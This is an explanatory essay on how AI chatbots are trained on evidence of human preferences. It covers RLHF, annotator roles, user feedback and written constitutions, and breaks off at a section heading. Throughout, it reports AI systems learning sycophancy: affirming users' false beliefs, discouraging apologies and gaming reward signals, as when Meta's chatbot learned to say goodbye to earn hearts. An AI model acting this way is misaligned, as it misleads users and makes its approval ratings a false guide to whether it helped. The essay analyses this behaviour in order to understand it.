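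The usual explanation is that people focus more on the prizes when they price a bet, because prices and prizes are both in dollars, and give more weight to the odds when they choose between bets. If people had a fixed ranking and both questions measured it, their answers should agree. Since they don't, Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering.

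This is a problem for Harsanyi and Railton, who assume that there is something definite a person would want under ideal conditions. If her conclusion depends on the order in which she hears the facts, the other people in the room or the form of the question, two equally fair procedures could lead her to different conclusions, and more information wouldn't necessarily remove the difference. It would then be wrong to describe either conclusion as what she really wanted all along.

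One reply is that constructed preferences are not arbitrary, because people construct them from more stable attitudes, such as a dislike of losing money or a love of the sea. Most people also know whether they prefer a holiday to a toothache. The Cornell students revised their choices in both directions, but average risk aversion did not clearly change, which is at least consistent with their choices varying around something stable. The objection is stronger for unfamiliar choices with several conflicting considerations, such as what to pay for the coast of Alaska.

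Another reply is that a preference can be a person's own even if she has just formed it. As Benjamin and his co-authors note, the philosopher Daniel Hausman treats a person's purified preference as an account of what matters most to her, which she can accept or dispute. On this view, reflection is more like making a decision than discovering an existing preference. The woman who books the flight has decided to fly for reasons she accepts. Rawls's method can be understood the same way, and he left open whether everyone would reach the same equilibrium. The choice-blindness experiments weaken this reply, though, because people also accept views that someone else has secretly put into their answers.

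In 1999, the psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade offered a more practical reply. They argued that if people construct their preferences, researchers need something like a building code for the procedures used to elicit them. Preferences can be built well or badly, as houses can, even if they didn't exist beforehand. By the same reasoning, a procedure is worse if it hides an important option, leaves out one side's arguments or rushes people into an answer. Such a code can rule out bad procedures, but it may leave more than one acceptable procedure.

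When several good procedures remain, researchers can try more than one and rely on the conclusions they agree on. Like Bernheim and Rangel's rule for choices, this will often leave a question open. The woman with the social media feed could look through a record of her evenings, spend a month without the feed, and talk to both friends who use it and friends who gave it up. If she wanted much less than three hours after each of these, that conclusion would be fairly secure, even if she still couldn't decide between thirty minutes and none.

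## What preference evidence are AI systems trained on?

Companies train chatbots on several kinds of evidence about what people want, including comparisons by paid annotators, users' reactions and later behaviour, and written principles. They also use automatic checks of whether an answer is correct. Only users' later behaviour is revealed preference in the economist's sense. Annotators' comparisons are not, because annotators are judging what someone else should receive. Companies now publish long statements of how their models should behave, but they say much less about how they weight each kind of evidence in training.

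### From example answers to rewards

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, a stage called pre-training. It can then continue almost any text, but it may respond to a question by adding more questions, as if it were completing a worksheet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI turned one such model, GPT-3, into InstructGPT, which was much better at doing what users asked. The work had four steps:

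1. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the model learned to imitate them. The examples covered about 13,000 prompts (requests to the model).
2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36.
3. A second model, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the answers that contractors preferred.
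4. The first model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

In the third step, training adjusts the reward model to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For one comparison it is

loss = −ln σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

Here r₁ is the score of the answer the contractor preferred and r₂ is the score of the other. If r₁ is 2 and r₂ is 1, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a contractor would prefer the first answer, and the loss is −ln(0.73) ≈ 0.31. If the contractor had preferred the other answer, the loss would have been −ln(0.27) ≈ 1.31, and training would have pushed the two scores towards each other. The 73% comes from the gap of 1 between the scores, using the logit formula from the coffee and tea example with the scale of the noise fixed at 1.

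The scores have the same limitation as the man's preference for coffee, because a gap between two scores measures how predictable a choice is, not how much it matters. If nine contractors in ten prefer an answer with tidy headings, the gap should be about 2.2. If only six in ten prefer an answer that avoids a dangerous medical error, because the other four missed the error, it should be about 0.4. Reinforcement learning would then reward the headings more than five times as much as the safer advice.

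In the fourth step, OpenAI subtracted a penalty when the model drifted too far from what it had learned from the examples. An answer that had become a million times more likely would lose 0.02 × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 0.28 points. That ratio is less extreme than it sounds, because any particular long answer is very unlikely to begin with. The penalty makes it harder for the model to find strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

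Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3 to GPT-3's own. The reward models predicted about 72% of the choices of the contractors they had learned from and 70% of other contractors' choices. Since contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, a reward model could predict a contractor's choice roughly as well as another contractor could.

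In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human comparisons to train AI systems on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, then watched pairs of clips, each lasting a second or two, and picked the better clip in each pair. The researchers also used about an hour of human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Comparisons are useful mainly for tasks like this, where success is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula.

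### Judging on someone else's behalf

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of training as based on revealed preference theory. The mathematics is similar, but the formula would fit any set of comparisons, including people's guesses about which of two parcels is heavier, so we can't infer from it what kind of judgment the data came from.

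A shopper gets what she chooses and gives up the alternative, but a contractor who ranks one AI answer above another receives neither, so she has little reason to pick the one she would like for herself. She does have a reason to pick the one the company would like. OpenAI tested candidates for this work on how often they agreed with its researchers, and used 75% agreement as a rough cut-off.

The instructions also told contractors to look past their own tastes and work out what the user meant, even if the request was badly phrased. Contractors put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A contractor who followed both sets of instructions would have ranked some answers differently in the two stages even if her own preferences had stayed the same.

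Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method aligned the model with the "stated preferences" of the contractors and researchers. This description is more accurate than "revealed", but it leaves out the person who will read the answer. Suppose a man asks for a note declining a wedding invitation. The contractor might choose the warmer of two drafts, unaware that he barely knows the couple and wanted two polite lines. Her choice is some evidence of what he wants, but it is only as reliable as her guess about him.

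*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles an annotator can have in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). She can apply the designers' views to cases they don't have time to judge. She can provide evidence, for example about whether a claim is true or what the public finds offensive. Or she can have some authority of her own, as a member of a panel that represents the public.

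The roles matter most when annotators disagree. If 60% of them call a joke offensive, designers who wanted their own view applied can decide for themselves whether it is. Designers who wanted to know what the public thinks should keep the 60–40 split as their finding. If the annotators have authority, the designers should accept the result of a fair vote even when they dislike it.

Coyne places InstructGPT in the first group because OpenAI's researchers said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. He places an early Anthropic study in the second because its workers could interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. He also warns that a company might select annotators who agree with it and present them as independent judges, making itself seem less responsible for the results than it is.

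Some comparisons come closer to the annotator's own preferences. For borderline cases, OpenAI told contractors in its guidelines to consider which answer they would rather receive from an assistant. But their judgment is then a stated preference about an imagined situation, so it has the same weaknesses as answers to other hypothetical questions.

Other comparisons may not reflect any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators have to rate even routine greetings, about which they may have no view. When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

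These are large changes, but they don't show that the remaining annotators were right. Consistent annotators may also hold different opinions from inconsistent ones, so removing the inconsistent ones could hide a real disagreement. A consistency check would also miss someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" when the company meant something broader.

### What each source measures

Users provide evidence too, and some training signals don't involve a new human judgment about each answer. The main sources measure quite different things:

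| Source | What it measures | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' comparisons under guidelines | Which answer a paid worker thinks fits the guidelines better | Judgment on someone else's behalf |
| Users' thumbs and emoji reactions | Whether a user approved or disapproved strongly enough to react | Stated approval, from the few who react |
| Users' side-by-side votes | Which of two answers a user prefers when she sees both | Stated preference |
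| Return visits, edits and accepted suggestions | What users do after an answer | Revealed preference |
| Written principles applied by another model | Whether an answer fits the principles, as that model interprets them | Considered judgment of the people who wrote them |
| Automatic checks | Whether a program passes its tests or a sum is right | Fact about the answer |

A side-by-side vote looks just like an annotator's comparison in the data, but the voter usually asked the question herself and knows why. She therefore knows better than the annotator what she meant, though she may be a worse judge of whether the answer is true, particularly if she asked because she didn't know.

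Edits and accepted suggestions are probably the most informative kind of behaviour in the table. A programmer has to deal with the consequences of keeping a suggested line of code, so keeping it is better evidence of his preferences than returning to the chatbot the next day, which he may do because the code failed. But he may also accept a line because he is tired or has missed a bug.

Automatic checks, such as running a program against a set of tests, avoid these problems because they don't measure preferences. But a program can pass every test and still be impossible for a colleague to read, and a person still has to decide that passing the tests should be rewarded.

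### Hearts for Meta's chatbot

Paid annotators may not share the priorities of the people who use a chatbot, so researchers at Meta wanted to learn from the users of its chatbot directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model partly on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can add to a message. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one.

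The researchers chose hearts partly because they were easy to interpret and, despite being rare, plentiful enough across so many users. They also checked which reactions went with retention, meaning that a new user was still active between 8 and 14 days after her first day. They adjusted for how much each person had used the chatbot on that first day:

| Ten-point rise in the share of first-day messages with | Change in the odds of staying |
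|---|---|
| A heart | +8% |
| A thumbs up | +5% |
| A thumbs down | −7% |

These effects are small. If a user had a 40% chance of staying, 8% higher odds would raise it to about 42%. A rise of ten percentage points is also very large when hearts appear on one message in a thousand. The figures also don't show that whatever prompts a heart makes people stay, since friendly people may both give more hearts and use chatbots for longer.

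Meta's researchers used hearts to measure satisfaction because hearts correlated with retention, which they assumed was a sign of satisfaction. The Facebook experiment gives a reason to doubt that assumption, because people can return to a product without being better off.

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict which messages had received a heart. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Its average score for each of ten versions of the chatbot also predicted the change in hearts from real users, with a correlation of 0.95.

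However, every message without a heart counted as a failure in the training data. Most people never react to anything, so the absence of a heart is very weak evidence that a message wasn't useful. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down proper refusals of harmful requests, because people rarely like being refused.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness score learned from annotators and 0.3 on a safety score. The researchers randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

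| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts from users, compared with baseline | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is small in absolute terms, at about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The reported margin of error for the moderate version's gain runs from under 1% to about 19%. The true margin is probably wider, because the calculation treats every message as independent, and one person can send many messages.

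The paper describes the aggressive version's helpfulness as 16% lower than the baseline's. This percentage means little, because adding 10 to every reward score would change it without changing any prediction. If the scores follow the formula above, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. That is a modest loss, but users gave more hearts to a version that annotators would have found less helpful. The rate of unsafe answers rose by about an eighth in relative terms, which fits poorly with the paper's claim that the method maintained safety.

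The most visible change was in tone. Both versions trained on hearts were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The aggressive version sometimes overused endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user kept typing gibberish, it repeatedly said goodbye. In another example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting.

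People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The goodbye was mostly a sign that the conversation had gone well, but training rewarded the model for saying goodbye. Armstrong's image system has the same problem, since it could earn its reward by writing "happy" on faces that weren't smiling.

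Meta's researchers chose hearts as a signal because they correlated with users coming back, yet the model learned to end conversations early with goodbyes. Ending a conversation might be good for some users, but the live test counted hearts, so it doesn't show whether people returned more often or were glad they had used the chatbot.

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score, instead of adding the two scores. A goodbye would then earn a reward when the user was leaving, but not in reply to "hello". That should help with this particular trick, but it relies on annotators to judge when users' reactions are misleading. The project began with the worry that annotators may not share users' priorities.

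### Principles on paper

Developers can use written principles to train a model without asking people about every answer. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to be less harmful without human labels of harmful answers. They wrote a short list of principles and had a model judge answers by them. The principles were visible, and the researchers could change them without paying for new labels.

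A model still has to interpret the principles it is given. If one of them is to avoid cruelty, the model has to decide whether a particular joke is cruel, and it does so partly from how people used the word in its pre-training text. Coyne therefore sees the method as combining the designers' principles with evidence from the pre-training text about what the words mean.

Anthropic has since moved away from a simple list, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out in detail the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its chatbot, Claude. According to the document, it plays a crucial role in training, and Anthropic wants all other training and guidance to be consistent with it. Its credited authors include several Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that some of its specialised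 models don't fully fit the constitution.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced these values as a guide for situations that instructions don't cover.

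Both documents state considered values. The people who wrote them could compare hard cases, argue about reasons and revise the text, much as in Rawls's method, whereas a user gives a thumbs up in a second. But the documents express what a company's staff and contributors think about how a model should treat other people, so they are not evidence of what any particular user would want on reflection.

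The difference matters because models are supposed to serve users' deeper aims under these documents. Claude's constitution requires it to consider users' long-term well-being as well as what they want right now, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic updates Claude's Constitution with sharper focus on ethics and safety*. Suppose the woman with the social media feed asks a chatbot at midnight for five more funny videos. The constitution gives the chatbot a reason to care about her sleep, but it can't show whether she would appreciate the chatbot mentioning it.

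A chatbot has to get that kind of evidence from her. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revised Model Spec explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people intend and prefer. If she told the chatbot last week that she wanted to stop watching videos at eleven, it could remind her. So a model can learn about preferences during use as well as during training, and the written principles cover how it should use what it learns.

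A published principle also doesn't show how a model behaves. OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the October Spec and that it was exploring new training methods, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI更新《模型规范》*, 2026).

### The undisclosed mix

After withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT too eager to please, OpenAI gave an unusually direct account of its training in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company said it first trains a model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which reflect whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its Model Spec, and whether users like them. Before releasing an update, it tests the new model with a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side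 answers, and how they use the model.

OpenAI said that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour, but it did not give the weights. It publishes reports called system cards with its major models, but it described these as accounts of its safety testing.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), most of them from Anthropic or a university, were similarly general. They wrote that training after pre-training now often includes artificial data generated from specifications or constitutions, and that human feedback still plays a central role, but they did not say how much either contributes. An outsider therefore can't work out from these accounts how far ChatGPT or Claude reflects annotators' judgments, users' approval or the companies' written principles.

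Academic papers often leave out basic facts too. Smart and colleagues reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, and only 29 gave the number of people who had rated the answers.

Meta's experiment shows how much the weights can matter. All three versions had the same helpfulness and safety rewards, and someone who read only a list of the company's aims could not have predicted which version would keep saying goodbye. Companies may still have good commercial reasons for keeping the mix secret, and a single set of weights might be hard to state when training has many stages.

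## What happens when AI is trained on immediate approval?

A chatbot trained on immediate approval can learn to flatter people and endorse what they have already decided, a fault known as sycophancy. Users often rate flattering answers highly, even when the answers confirm a false belief or make them less willing to apologise, so ratings alone may not reveal the problem. But some people may knowingly want an agreeable chatbot, and a company that overrides their approval has to rely on its own judgment of what is good for them.

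### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing it four days later.

The update combined several changes, including one to the chatbot's memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial by itself, but it believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

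A small shift in the weights given to different training signals can be enough to make a flattering answer score higher than a candid one. As an invented example, suppose a man asks whether he should quit his job to sell candles. The main signal gives a candid answer 2 points and a flattering one 1, while the thumbs signal gives them 1 and 3. The candid answer wins by 1.7 to 1.6 if the main signal has 70% of the weight, but loses by 1.6 to 1.8 if it has 60%.

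OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem, and each relied on different evidence:

| Stage | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Users' thumbs, a form of stated approval | Probably favoured agreeable answers |
| Automated tests | Scores on fixed sets of questions | Generally good, but no release test tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a few users | Ratings, side-by-side choices and usage | Users seemed to like the model |
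| Hands-on testing | Considered judgment of staff who knew the Model Spec well | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |
| First two days after release | Early usage, user feedback and internal signals | The behaviour was clearly wrong |

OpenAI released the model because users in the trial liked it, despite testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check on the training because both relied heavily on users' immediate reactions. If people give a thumbs up to flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in both training and the trial.

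The testers compared the model with written principles that discouraged sycophancy, so they had a better chance of noticing it. But their warning was vague, because they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and some were more worried about tone and style. If a company held back every model that felt slightly off to someone, it might release very few.

User feedback also helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw the update, so the case doesn't show that users' opinions are worthless. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A compliment that pleases someone once may annoy her the tenth time. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, and later said it would block a release over a model's personality even if the trial results looked good.

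This is a company's early account of its own mistake, and several things changed at once, so we can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Meta's experiment with heart reactions is clearer evidence that rewarding approval changes a chatbot's manner, because the versions differed only in how much weight they gave to hearts. But Meta's chatbot developed a different fault, saying goodbye too often.

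### Advice about quarrels

Sycophancy extended beyond one faulty update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

That figure appears to be a difference in percentage points, so the gap is larger than it sounds. When people responded to general requests for advice, they endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The Decoder reported that the models' rates were 38 to 55 points higher, so even the lowest was about twice the human rate.

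The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the community had decided the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. They also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being the person at fault in one of the Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows the effect of the supportive version on seven-point scales, for one of the imagined experiments and the real one:

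| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

The first two rows give a reason to doubt that the supportive chatbot was better, even though the last two rows alone would lead someone to conclude that it was. This applies at least to the imagined conflicts, where outsiders had already judged the person to be at fault. In the real conflicts, nobody had heard the other side, so some people may have been right not to apologise. The researchers also measured intentions, which people often fail to act on.

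A more serious limitation is that the experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. The differences could therefore come partly from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than from flattery making them less willing. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), including Cheng, compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. Among 1,099 participants, a single flattering conversation did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The researchers did not report whether it affected willingness to apologise, so both results can be right, but the harm from flattery alone may be smaller than the table suggests.

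In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University called sycophancy a predictable by-product of rewarding what users prefer. But Meng also questioned the comparison between AI and people, because strangers on the internet may be blunter than the friends we usually ask for advice, who flatter us too. Simanaitis (2026) quotes this objection in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*.

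Cheng and colleagues replied that the right comparison depends on whether the user wants an editor, an assistant or an impartial adviser. They had chosen people with no stake in the conflict because many people expect a chatbot to be impartial. That choice is reasonable when a user asks whether she was unfair to her sister, but less so when a user only wants sympathy.

### Ratings of conversations with Claude

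Most of these people were in experiments, but Sharma and colleagues looked at ordinary use of Claude. They asked whether conversations risked distorting what users believed, what they judged to be right or what they did. For example, Claude might confirm a user's suspicion that the government is plotting against him, declare that his partner is a narcissist, or write a break-up message that he sends word for word.

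The researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have about 76,000 such conversations a day. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

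To find out whether users liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues classified over 500,000 others that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. They also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened:

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs up |
|---|---|
| Risked distorting beliefs, value judgments or actions | Above average |
| Showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
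| Showed signs of a distorted value judgment | Well below average |
| Showed signs that the user had acted against their own values | Well below average |

The method partly guarantees the apparent result that people notice when a chatbot distorts their actions but not when it distorts their beliefs. The signs of distorted judgments and actions often included regret, as when someone sent a message that Claude had written and then told Claude "it wasn't me". A user who writes that is unlikely to give a thumbs up. The signs of a false belief included thanking Claude for opening the user's eyes. The high ratings in these cases still show why approval is a poor test of truth, since someone who has accepted a falsehood has no reason to complain about it.

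The finding about risky conversations also has limits, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. A rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have liked something other than the risky part. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. The people who give ratings may not be typical users, and the classifiers sometimes make mistakes. The pattern held across subjects, so it isn't only due to people giving higher ratings when they talk about relationships. The researchers argue that users who noticed these risks and disliked them should have given lower ratings.

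High ratings do harm only if training rewards the behaviour that earned them. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite risky answers, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to select the best answer from increasingly large sets. If the reward model favoured risky answers, as users appeared to, the share of risky answers selected should have risen as the sets grew. It hardly changed. A reward model trained on broader aims may therefore neither worsen the problem nor do much to correct it.

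### Liking a chatbot and learning from it

Braden Hall and William Hart asked 438 people to discuss a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, one challenged them, and the third was a popular model with its usual settings. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again, according to *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on the experiment. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The popular model had much the same effects as the validating one.

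The experiment measured whether people felt they had learned something, but did not test whether they had. Longer replies could mean that people were thinking more deeply or that they were defending themselves. Even so, a company that asked only which chatbot people wanted to use again would have missed a benefit that users reported.

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people each hold short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging. Of these people, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Almost half preferred one of the other two, so if a company used such votes to train a single model for everybody, the majority's taste could become the default for people who don't share it.

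In a longer experiment, 1,364 people either talked to one of the three chatbots every other day for three weeks or used none. Those with the flattering chatbot felt better after each conversation than those with the neutral one, but their general mood at the end was no better. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people. This difference is small and satisfaction was not one of the main outcomes, so the result needs confirming. The lack of improvement in general mood is a reason not to treat approval after each conversation as a measure of well-being.

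The chatbots people choose also differ from the ones they say they want. In another of Ibrahim's studies, people said they valued understanding and validation much more from friends and family than from AI. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes a survey in which chatbot users said they wanted to be challenged and corrected more. As with engagement-ranked feeds, a system that learned only from users' reactions would miss these wishes.

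### When approval deserves respect

Some people who approve of agreeable answers may know what they want. A widow who asks a chatbot whether she did enough for her husband may want comfort, and a list of things she could have done differently would be cruel. Someone who struggles to write may be glad to send an apology a chatbot drafted, and it may express her values better than her own attempt. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone else is not harmful in itself and that the high ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

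Somebody also has to decide when users' approval is mistaken. If OpenAI or Anthropic marks down an answer that users like, it replaces their view of what is good for them with its own. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that replaces a user's value judgments with its own can disempower her, even if it is meant to help. A chatbot that always urged people to apologise could disempower them as easily as one that always told them they were right.

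One way to respect users' judgment is to let them choose how a chatbot behaves. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned to offer several default personalities, and users could already give ChatGPT standing instructions. Lee cites a simulation by researchers at Georgia Tech in which a single instruction not to simply agree cut the number of answers that endorsed delusions by 73.8%. But someone who believes a delusion may see no reason to give that instruction. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that choice will be enough, because most people in their experiment chose flattery. However, the chatbots had no labels and the conversations were short, so the experiment does not show what people would choose if they knew how each chatbot worked and how it might affect them.

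Warmth can also be separated from agreement to some extent. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, endorsing people's behaviour made them less willing to repair a conflict, but a friendly tone did not. A company could therefore keep its chatbot friendly while rewarding fewer endorsements. It would probably still lose some approval, because people preferred the one of Ibrahim's three chatbots that agreed with them, even though all three had the same instructions about tone.

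The case for overriding approval is strongest when users misunderstand what they are getting. If a woman asks for encouragement before a job interview, her thumbs up is good evidence that she got what she wanted. But Cheng's participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair" when it was only repeating their own views. If they wanted an impartial opinion, their approval doesn't show that they wanted flattery, and a developer who stops rewarding flattery is not overruling their wishes. The developer still has to judge what an impartial answer would be, which is hard when the chatbot has heard only one side of a quarrel.

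## Can AI learn from considered values instead?

Developers who stop rewarding immediate approval need other evidence of what people want. In small trials, AI systems have predicted people's judgments somewhat better after prompting those people to reflect. But hardly anyone has checked whether people still endorse the results later, and a system that prompts reflection can also influence what people conclude. Some researchers argue that AI shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences at all, however carefully people form them.

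Researchers have built and tested at least four methods:

| Method | What people provided | What counted as success | Check on later endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | Judgments of a simulated agent's behaviour, with reasons | Predicting their judgments of new cases | None |
| Value-ranked feeds | Questionnaire answers or slider settings for 19 values | People could tell which feed followed their values | None |
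| Reflection while scrolling | Topics to see more of or avoid | More revisions, and more videos on the topics people wanted | Ratings after each session, but none after the study |
| Moral graph | Values they described in an interview, and judgments of which were wiser | People felt represented and thought the result fair | None after the trial |

### A dialogue about respect

People struggle to write useful instructions for an AI agent, so a system might learn more by helping them work out what they think. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* tested this with 21 people at the University of Waterloo. In a simulation, four agents each owned an orchard on a small grid. Participants watched one of the agents gather apples and judged whether it behaved respectfully.

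The system first showed each participant a few varied clips, and she said whether each was respectful and why. A language model then guessed which features she was relying on, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others. She explained why each feature did or didn't matter to her, and could revise her answers. The system then asked her about the clip with the most uncertain prediction. A clip predicted to be respectful with 55% probability and disrespectful with 45% had an uncertainty of 1 − |0.55 − 0.45| = 0.9, while a 95–5 split had an uncertainty of only 0.1.

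Finally, a language model used the whole dialogue to judge new clips. It was right 68% of the time, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective part and 50% for guessing. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas adapted from the Moral Machine, and the corresponding figures were 65% and 53%. With so few people, the real advantage could be from 4 to 27 percentage points.

The participants judged the test clips after the dialogue, and several said the system's suggestions had changed what they meant by respect. The version without reflection may therefore have been predicting their judgments from a definition they had since abandoned. Some of the reflective version's advantage could come from people moving towards the language model's ideas, rather than from the model learning theirs. Asking them to judge the clips again a week later would have shown whether the new definitions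 lasted.

The dialogue was also slow, taking about 16 minutes in the first study and 18 in the second. At the speed they worked, participants could have labelled 30 cases without discussion in about eight minutes. Simple models trained on 30 labels from one person scored 59% on respect but 79% on the driving dilemmas, where they easily beat the dialogue. The comparison favoured the simple models, because they received each dilemma as a list of numbers and the dialogue used GPT-3.5, a language model that is now several generations old.

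Reflection seems to have helped most where people disagreed. One participant judged respect only by whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others each used seven features. A model trained on everyone's labels for respect did no better than guessing.

### Feeds ranked by values

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, re-ranked American users' own X feeds by the 19 basic values that Epstein and colleagues used in their study of X. A language model rated how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6. A post's score was the weighted sum of these ratings, with each value given a weight between −1 and 1.

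Suppose a woman gives caring a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −0.5. A post about neighbours cooking for a sick friend, rated 5 for caring and 0 for wealth, scores 5. A millionaire's post about his own generosity, rated 3 for caring and 6 for wealth, scores 3 − 3 = 0 and ranks lower.

In the first experiment, 141 people answered a 57-item questionnaire about their values. They then saw two unlabelled feeds, one ranked by X and one ranked by one of their top values, and identified the value-based feed 76% of the time. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised their own feed 73% of the time if they had changed one slider and about 62% of the time if they had changed more than one.

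Recognition is a sensible first test, because a feed can't follow someone's values if their settings have no visible effect. But Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did not ask which feed people would rather read, and someone could recognise a feed full of posts about caring yet find it dull. Among the 47 people who could adjust all the sliders, the settings correlated with their questionnaire answers at only 0.39 on average. One reason may be that people don't want to read about everything they value, so someone who values safety may not want a feed about burglaries.

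### Reflection while scrolling

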